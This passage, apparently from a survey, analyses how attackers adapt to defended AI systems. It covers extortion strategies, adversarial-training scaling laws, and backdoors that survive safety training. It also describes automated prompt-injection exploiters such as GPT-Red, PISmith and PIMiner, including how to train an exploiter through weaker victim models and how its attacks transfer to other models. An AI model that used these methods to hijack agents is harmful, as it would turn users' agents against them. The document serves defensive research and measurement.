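The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over many rounds the changes average zero. The last column is always 26 times the change, so it averages zero too. This gives the relation above, whatever strategy the victim uses.

If the victim always defects, both players average 1, but if it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. The extortioner gains three points for every point the victim gains, so a victim that learns to improve its own score ends up cooperating with an opponent that often defects. Extortion can also work on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that it earned more than a generous strategy in the laboratory when sessions were long enough and players knew they faced a computer.

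Extortion does badly in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners increasingly meet each other. Two extortioners average only 1 each, since each can have three times the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero. An extortioner also averages 1 against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat players average 3 against each other. Even among players who always cooperate, extortioners score higher only until they make up four ninths of the population. These population effects don't help a single victim facing a single extortioner.

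That victim may do better by refusing to adapt. If the victim sticks to tit-for-tat, the extortioner averages a payoff of 1 and can improve only by cooperating, much as greedy play gained nothing against the agents trained with Advantage Alignment. But if the extortioner doesn't adapt either, the victim gets 1 instead of the 1.91 it would get by adapting.

### Which updates protect the victim

An update protects the victim if the attacker can't predict it or can't gain by influencing it. If the victim updates by a deterministic rule that responds to recent play, the attacker can do both, however often the rule runs. In a zero-sum game, a randomized no-regret rule is enough to protect the victim, and so is a fixed equilibrium policy if the victim has one. In other games, the victim needs low swap regret.

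An agent that adapts quickly to each change in its opponent's behavior can still be exploited. Fikioris and colleagues describe a learner that has low regret over every stretch of a match. In a game with three actions per player, an exploiter that switches moves at the right times still averages a payoff of 1/2 per round against this learner, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

Even low swap regret does not always protect agents that interact in more complicated ways. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* that one opponent, such as the owner of a marketplace, can exploit several independent learners together even if each has no swap regret. They construct rules that prevent this, but the learners must coordinate on them and solve for an equilibrium every round, which is impractical in large games. If the victim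 has a limited budget over many rounds, no rule can guarantee low regret, though Fikioris and colleagues found one that caps the exploiter's gain. Hartline adds that games with private information or several moves require stronger conditions than low swap regret.

A developer who retrains an agent on its past interactions also follows an update rule, but more slowly. An attacker who can predict which interactions will become training data could behave harmlessly, or lose on purpose, until the agent has learned to expect that behavior. Fixing a specific weakness leaves the attacker less to exploit, if the developer chooses the training examples rather than taking whatever opponents supply.

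## How the attacker's cost grows as the defender spends more

A developer who retrains an agent against known attacks can usually pay for another round. In Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as repairing the weaknesses, so most of any extra budget would go into the search. The value of that spending depends on how much it raises the attacker's costs. If those costs rise in proportion to the defense budget, doubling the budget doubles them, but if they rise more slowly, each further increase in the budget adds less protection.

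### Adversarial training at many sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* on two families of open language models. They used ten sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. For six of their seven tasks, they turned the models into classifiers, which read a text and choose between two labels. These tasks included recognizing spam, judging whether a movie review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched. The seventh task tested whether chat models refused harmful requests.

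An attack on a classifier succeeds if it makes the model mislabel a text it had labeled correctly. All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. BEAST builds a string token by token, keeping the most promising candidates. GCG uses the target model's weights to estimate which single-token changes will help and keeps the best one at each step.

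In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts and added them to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts, some clean and some from the pool. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

Attackers could win back some of this by spending more. If ρ is the success rate and κ is the attacker's compute, the results roughly followed

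log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b

where a and b depend on the model and the task. If a were 1, an attacker with a 2% success rate would reach 17% by spending ten times as much.

### What a slope below one means

For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute that GCG needed per text to succeed on 2% of texts against the compute already spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means that

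attack compute = constant × (defense compute)^s

With a slope of 1, the two sides' costs would rise in proportion. Every line in the paper is shallower. The paper does not give the slopes, so the values below are only illustrations.

| Slope | Attacker's cost if the defender spends 10 times as much | Attacker's cost if the defender spends 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 10 | × 100 |
| 0.75 | × 5.6 | × 32 |
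| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 10 |
| 0.25 | × 1.8 | × 3.2 |

At a slope of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in defense spending forces only a tenfold increase in attack spending.

That can still be worthwhile for the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every text. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who doesn't care which text gets through needs about 50 texts per success, or 50 times the compute shown on the plot. A spammer who wants thousands of successes has to spend that much compute thousands of times. If each success costs more than it earns, the attack loses money even if the defender never updates the model.

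At every level of defender compute, attacking larger models took more compute relative to what the defender had used. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues don't estimate how large that model would have to be.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every movie review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, it did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

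### Attacks that the training left out

Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. They did much worse when the attacker kept using GCG but moved the adversarial string, which always came at the end of the text during training. No model size was reliably protected when the string came at the start. When it came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. Howe and colleagues ran the start-of-text test only once per model because of its cost, so those results are less certain.

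The attacker's cost grew more slowly with the defender's spending when the attack differed from those in the defender's training data. A defender's spending therefore buys protection mainly against attacks similar to those it trained on.

### The defense cost of a fixed target

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the same experiments to study how the cost of defense grows with the size of the model. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before seeing any results, which prevents a researcher from choosing the method that gives the most striking answer.

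Defense cost here means all the compute used for adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples, until GCG's success rate falls to 10% or less. The rate also has to stay there at the next measurement, and accuracy on clean texts can't change by more than two percentage points. GCG always gets 128 steps. Canale then fitted

defense cost = constant × N^α

where N is the number of parameters. An α of 1 would mean that defense takes a constant share of pretraining compute, because every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text.

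| Task | α | 95% interval | Interval allowing for eight analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Movie reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

Canale required the wider interval to lie entirely below 0.9 before concluding that scale helps, so the word-length result is undecided. On spam, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much defense compute. Defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

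These exponents help explain why larger models favored the defender. Running 128 steps of GCG takes ten times as much compute against a model ten times larger, while adversarial training on spam takes only four times as much. But if pretraining the larger model counts as part of the defense, the defender's compute also rises about tenfold, and the advantage disappears. The defender keeps the advantage only if the developer wanted the larger model anyway.

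The exponents may be too low because the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest models were trained for up to 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, which probably raised the attacker's cost against them. The four smallest models shared one procedure, but a fit to those four gives an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the change in procedure lowered the exponents.

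Models trained only against RandomToken did not reach the 10% target against GCG at any size or amount of training tested. GCG's lowest success rates against them were between 15% and 35%.

Canale also experimented with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a secret trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 models and then tried to train it away. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every model size. When they didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The backdoor sat in a separate component that the safety training couldn't edit, so it may have been unusually persistent.

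### From small classifiers to agents

Neither study gives a slope for a deployed agent. An attacker who faces a classifier has to flip one answer, while an agent may take dozens of steps and can make mistakes at any of them. Outsiders usually can't run GCG on a commercial agent because they don't have its weights. Developers also add filters and other safeguards that Howe and colleagues didn't test. These differences could make the slope steeper or shallower.

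Work on chat models suggests another reason for caution, because attackers can choose the method that needs the least compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the compute needed to make models comply with harmful requests. It compared GCG with PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, and with a set of ready-made templates. The table gives the average compute used per request, in trillions of operations, by the time half of the requests had succeeded.

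| Qwen2.5 model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

GCG took twenty times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, while templates took only 2.8 times as much. Part of that gap arises because the totals include a judging model, whose compute doesn't depend on the victim's size. But templates needed the least compute at every size, so a defender who measured only GCG would greatly overestimate how much an attacker needs. Even GCG took only 3 to 10 GPU-hours for a run on 200 requests, or at most three GPU-minutes per request.

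Training that isn't meant to improve a model's defenses can also make it easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive training stages. After it had learned from example answers, templates needed 52.4 trillion operations to reach the halfway mark. After two further stages, they needed only 25.7 trillion.

### Why the balance could reverse

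Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that extra investment by both sides can favor attack at first and defense later. One of their models has an attacker and a defender searching the same software for flaws. Suppose that there are N flaws, that each side finds them at random, and that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, neither more than N, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

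A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, this gives:

| Defender's effort | Flaws only the attacker finds, at equal effort | Effort the attacker needs for one such flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When the attacker and defender each search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Past the halfway point, the defender has already found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

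The same model predicts a slope like those in Howe and colleagues' plot. The attacker needs N/(N − D) units of effort to find one usable flaw, and on logarithmic axes the slope of that curve is D/(N − D). The slope is below one until the defender has found half of the flaws, and above one after that. A slope of 0.5 would mean the defender has found a third of them. A slope below one today could therefore become steeper later, if the defender can keep finding flaws.

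The reversal requires a defender who can eventually cover every weakness, and whose repairs work. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this holds for missile defense. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor stops its target 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through. If both sides build ten times as many, ten times as many missiles get through, so the defender never catches up.

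So far, defending learned agents has looked more like missile defense than like securing software. The retrained Go programs still lost a few percent of their games to exploiters they had trained against, and researchers kept finding new variations of the ring attack. Spending more on the same training method might not fix these weaknesses, though a better method could.

### Covering the whole of a small game

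Limit hold'em poker is one game in which a defender did cover every situation. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that plays the two-player version. Cepheus trained against a copy of itself rather than against exploiters. The two copies made 1,579 passes over the whole game tree, adjusting their play to reduce regret at every decision point.

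Computing the poker program in "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years. At an illustrative 3 cents per core-hour, that would cost about $240,000. A best response to the finished program wins 0.000986 big blinds a hand, compared with 0.037 against the least exploitable earlier program. Bowling and colleagues calculate that someone who played that best response perfectly for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

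Cepheus is protected because an attacker can win so little from it. With a big blind of $10, a perfect exploiter would earn about a cent a hand, or $24 for a 12-hour day. The attack would hardly be worth the time even if finding the best response cost nothing.

The same approach would be hopeless in a much larger game such as no-limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues note that, in past work, a thousandfold increase in decision points required at least a thousandfold increase in computation.

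### An attacker built by the defender

Developers of language-model agents can't cover every situation, so they have to search for the attacks that matter. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its own models, using about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. GPT-Red learned by reinforcement learning alongside varied defenders. It earned rewards for making a defender fail, for example through prompt injection, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

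In a test on the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier, with no loss of general ability. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

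At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker as good as GPT-Red would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it in-house. But the 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data, and in Go that kind of resistance did not carry over to newly trained exploiters. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and recording how much compute it needed would give a better estimate of the protection OpenAI gained. OpenAI reports no such test.

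## When the exploiter cannot find a first success

In September 2026, outside researchers Yin, Jin and colleagues (*Climbing the Hill*, 2026) trained a new 4-billion-parameter attacker against Luna and Terra, two models from the GPT-5.6 family. They used PISmith, a training method that had broken many earlier defenses, but the trained attacker failed in every test. PISmith learns from successful attacks, and the attacker had none against these two models.

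### Why complete failure teaches nothing

PISmith has the exploiter write a group of texts for the same case, 15 by default. Each text scores 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Training then makes a text more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If one text in 15 works, it gets an advantage of 3.7 and each failure gets −0.27, so the exploiter learns to write more texts like the successful one. If all 15 fail, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 15 succeed. When each attempt works with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures is

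1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

A training run of 15,000 queries contains 1,000 groups of 15:

| Chance that one attempt works | Groups with both outcomes | Expected number in 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 794 |
| 1% | 14% | 140 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0015% | 0.015 |

In the last row, the exploiter would need a million attempts on average to see its first success. At the earlier illustrative figures for agents (20,000 tokens per attempt and $1 per million tokens), that would cost $20,000, compared with $300 for 15,000 attempts. The barrier is therefore cost, although one success would probably not be enough to learn from.

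When successes are rare but not absent, the result depends heavily on the training method. Yin and colleagues designed PISmith for this situation and tested it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. An attacker trained with standard reinforcement learning began to write near-copies of the few texts that worked, stopped exploring, and ended with a success rate of 5%. PISmith rewards variety while successes are scarce and also gives extra weight to each success. Rewarding variety alone raised the rate to 57%, and extra weight alone raised it to 9%. The two together produced the 87% reported earlier.

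### Training through weaker victims

Yin and colleagues trained one exploiter against a sequence of increasingly robust language models, much as the Go exploiter started against old versions of KataGo. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases in which agents shop, manage code on GitHub or handle everyday tasks. The exploiter trained only on the 180 GitHub cases, and in testing it wrote ten texts for each of all 560 cases.

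| Victims in training, in order | Victim in the test | Attempts that worked | Cases with a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

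RL-Hammer, despite its easier second victim, also scored 0% against both.

A useful first victim must be easier to beat than the next one, but it must also share some weakness with it. The exploiter trained on GPT-4o-mini beat that model with texts that openly contradicted the user's request, a tactic that stronger models are trained to reject. GPT-5-nano was harder to fool, so the exploiter trained on it had to learn a less blatant approach, which carried over to Luna.

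Yin and colleagues check whether the exploiter can find a first success before starting each training stage. They freeze the exploiter and run it against the next victim ten times on each of the 180 training cases. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it had no successes against Terra in 1,800 attempts. After it had also trained on Luna, 1.9% of attempts succeeded, and 6.1% of cases had at least one success. That success rate was far too low to be much use in an attack, but it was high enough for the exploiter to start learning. Training against Terra then raised the two figures to 29.2% and 58.3% on the same cases.

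A first success may be rare rather than impossible, since zero successes in 1,800 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%. The exploiter that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra ended with a 0.9% success rate, so it probably found a few successes along the way. Its final successes were concentrated in about nine of the 560 cases, where roughly half of its texts worked. With a longer run, it might have learned to succeed in more cases. If so, the Luna stage saved queries but wasn't strictly necessary.

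At PISmith's usual settings, 180 cases would take 27,000 agent runs per stage, or 81,000 for three stages. All three stages would cost about $1,600 at the illustrative price, though strong models can cost much more per token. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the family. Without any training on Sol, the finished Terra exploiter succeeded at least once in 16.7% of the GitHub cases. Training against Terra worked from a lower starting rate of 6.1%, so money seems to be the main obstacle to a fourth stage.

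### New models and new versions

The Terra exploiter also worked on six models it had never trained against:

| Victim | Attempts that worked | Cases with a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

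Before training, the same small model had no successes against five of these and succeeded in 0.2% of cases against Muse-Spark-1.2. The Qwen model in the table had been trained to resist attackers that adapt.

One more stage of training, against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raised success within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released version 1.3, which it said was better at resisting prompt injection. Without further training, the exploiter trained on version 1.2 still succeeded against 1.3 in 73.9% of cases, though its success rate per attempt fell from 61.9% to 45.4%. The exploit kept working after the update, contrary to the assumption behind the earlier update calculations. An attacker paid per success would have kept about three quarters of the income at no extra cost.

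Attacks don't always transfer this well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG to optimize attack strings on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The strings worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strings were fixed and padded with mostly meaningless tokens. The Terra exploiter writes a new text in ordinary language for each case, and it had trained against a much more robust model. Either difference could explain why its attacks transferred better.

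Transfer lets an attacker reuse the work of getting a first success on one model to attack others. Training an exploiter that succeeded against Terra took three stages. If each of the six other models needed its own three-stage sequence, attacking all seven would take 21 stages. Starting from the finished Terra exploiter and adding one stage for each other model, as with Muse-Spark, would take nine in total. An attacker who accepts the rates in the table needs only the original three stages, and someone who obtains a copy of the exploiter needs none. Defenders can also share the exploiter, which saves them from having to find their own attacks for adversarial training.

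### What would break the sequence

The procedure stops if the attacker has no model to train on that the current exploiter can beat even occasionally. A developer could try to cause this by withdrawing its older models, since GPT-5-nano and Luna, the two stepping stones to Terra, both came from OpenAI. But an attacker can also practice on other companies' models, and nobody can withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded. The procedure would therefore stop only if no available model from any company could serve as a stepping stone, or if the new model's remaining weaknesses were unlike those of any other available model.

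A more dependable defense makes success impossible instead of rare. Ma and colleagues found that their AutoDojo attack, which got past several filters, did much worse against defenses that restrict what an agent may do. Two of these, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. If the rules are right, no wording gets an attacker's account number through, so s is zero and no sequence of easier victims helps the exploiter.

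Such rules can also block legitimate work. CaMeL reduced the agents' ability to finish ordinary tasks more than any other defense did on four of five models. ROPE and a third system, Progent, reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but AutoDojo still succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. The rules are also hard to write when the user relies on outside content for the details. For example, someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to take the payee from that file.

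### Learning from failed attempts

The barrier is specific to exploiters that learn only whether each attempt worked. An attacker with the victim's weights can measure progress long before the first success, using the loss

loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

where the sum runs over the tokens the attacker wants the victim to produce. If a change raises the probability of the whole output from one in a billion to one in a million, the loss falls by 6.9, even though the attack would still almost never work.

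General-purpose models can now improve the methods that use this signal. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, wrote and tested attack algorithms in a loop. In one run of 100 experiments, the agents tried only to make three models, all unrelated to the eventual victim, produce random tokens. The best algorithm from that run then succeeded in all 50 test cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model hardened against injection. The best earlier method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded in 82%. The agents had started with 33 published methods and mostly recombined parts of them. When Opus started with GCG alone in a similar experiment, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. Like GCG, the new algorithms need the victim's weights.

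An attacker without the victim's weights can get guidance from another model, as AutoInject does. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score each attempt from 1 to 10 on how willing the victim seemed to go along with it. The scores were often wrong. When GPT-5-mini predicted success against GPT-5, the attack worked only 29% of the time.

In the experiments, more capable models wrote much more successful attacks, especially when the same text had to work across many different tasks. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of these texts rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5 itself. But commercial models may refuse to write attacks. In an early version of the experiment, 47% of GPT-5-mini's unsuccessful searches ended with a refusal or an empty answer. A small open model trained to attack doesn't have this problem.

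### A general-purpose attacker with notes

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an attacker called PIMiner from Claude Opus 4.7. PIMiner keeps a library of written notes on which strategies worked, against which models and on what kinds of task, while the model's weights stay unchanged. For each new case, it loads the three most relevant notes and makes up to ten attempts, analyzing each failure before trying again. Even a run with no successes adds to the library, because PIMiner records where each strategy failed.

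PIMiner built its library from 20 cases in each of two benchmarks, attacking four models. At up to ten attempts per case, that took at most 1,600 agent runs, about a tenth of PISmith's 15,000 queries. The paper's reported cost of about $20 covers only the victim models. The attacker, Opus 4.7, would have added about $127 at ordinary prices, but the researchers used a subscription instead. The paper estimates that 10,000 training queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100, so the two approaches may have similar total costs, with PIMiner mostly moving the expense from the victim to the attacker.

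The next table shows success within ten attempts on 30 AgentDojo cases and on 21 cases from IPIArena, a benchmark that also includes coding and computer use. PIMiner had trained on Sonnet 4.5 but not on the other three models.

| Victim | AgentDojo | IPIArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.3% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

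Against Opus 4.5, each percentage represents a single successful case.

The notes are also easy to share. They are text files, so whoever builds a library of them can pass on much of what they learned. When Wang and colleagues gave the library to an older search method that used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its attacker, the method's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%.

### Whether exploiters still need to be specialized

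Against moderately robust victims, a general-purpose attacker does about as well as a small trained one. On AgentDojo, the general-purpose PIMiner succeeded in 73% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and 63% against GPT-4.1-nano. PISmith, which trains a separate exploiter for each victim, succeeded in 78% and 81%. Against GPT-5-nano, PIMiner succeeded in 53% of cases and PISmith in 38%, but PISmith later reached 75% after training on a wider range of tasks. PIMiner was tested on only 30 cases, so each of its figures could be off by about 17 points.

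Dedicated training still seems worthwhile against more robust victims. It more than doubled success within ten attempts against Muse-Spark-1.2, whereas PIMiner had almost no success against Opus 4.5. These results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6 and Yin and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5. A stronger general-purpose model might also close the gap, as the results with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini suggest.

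The trained exploiters are also becoming less specialized. The one that beat KataGo rarely beat other Go programs, but the Terra exploiter works on models from several companies. By the test applied earlier to bargaining models, the Terra exploiter is closer to a specialist in prompt injection than to an exploiter of one victim, so an owner can't expect to stop it by fixing a flaw that only one model has.

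An attacker could also combine the two approaches, using a general-purpose model to find the first successes and a small trained model to learn from them. Wang and colleagues mention that the successful attacks such systems collect could be used to train stronger attackers. PIMiner succeeded in about 4% of its cases against Opus 4.5, not far below the 6.1% success rate from which the small exploiter began to learn against Terra. Neither paper tests whether a small model could learn from another attacker's successes.
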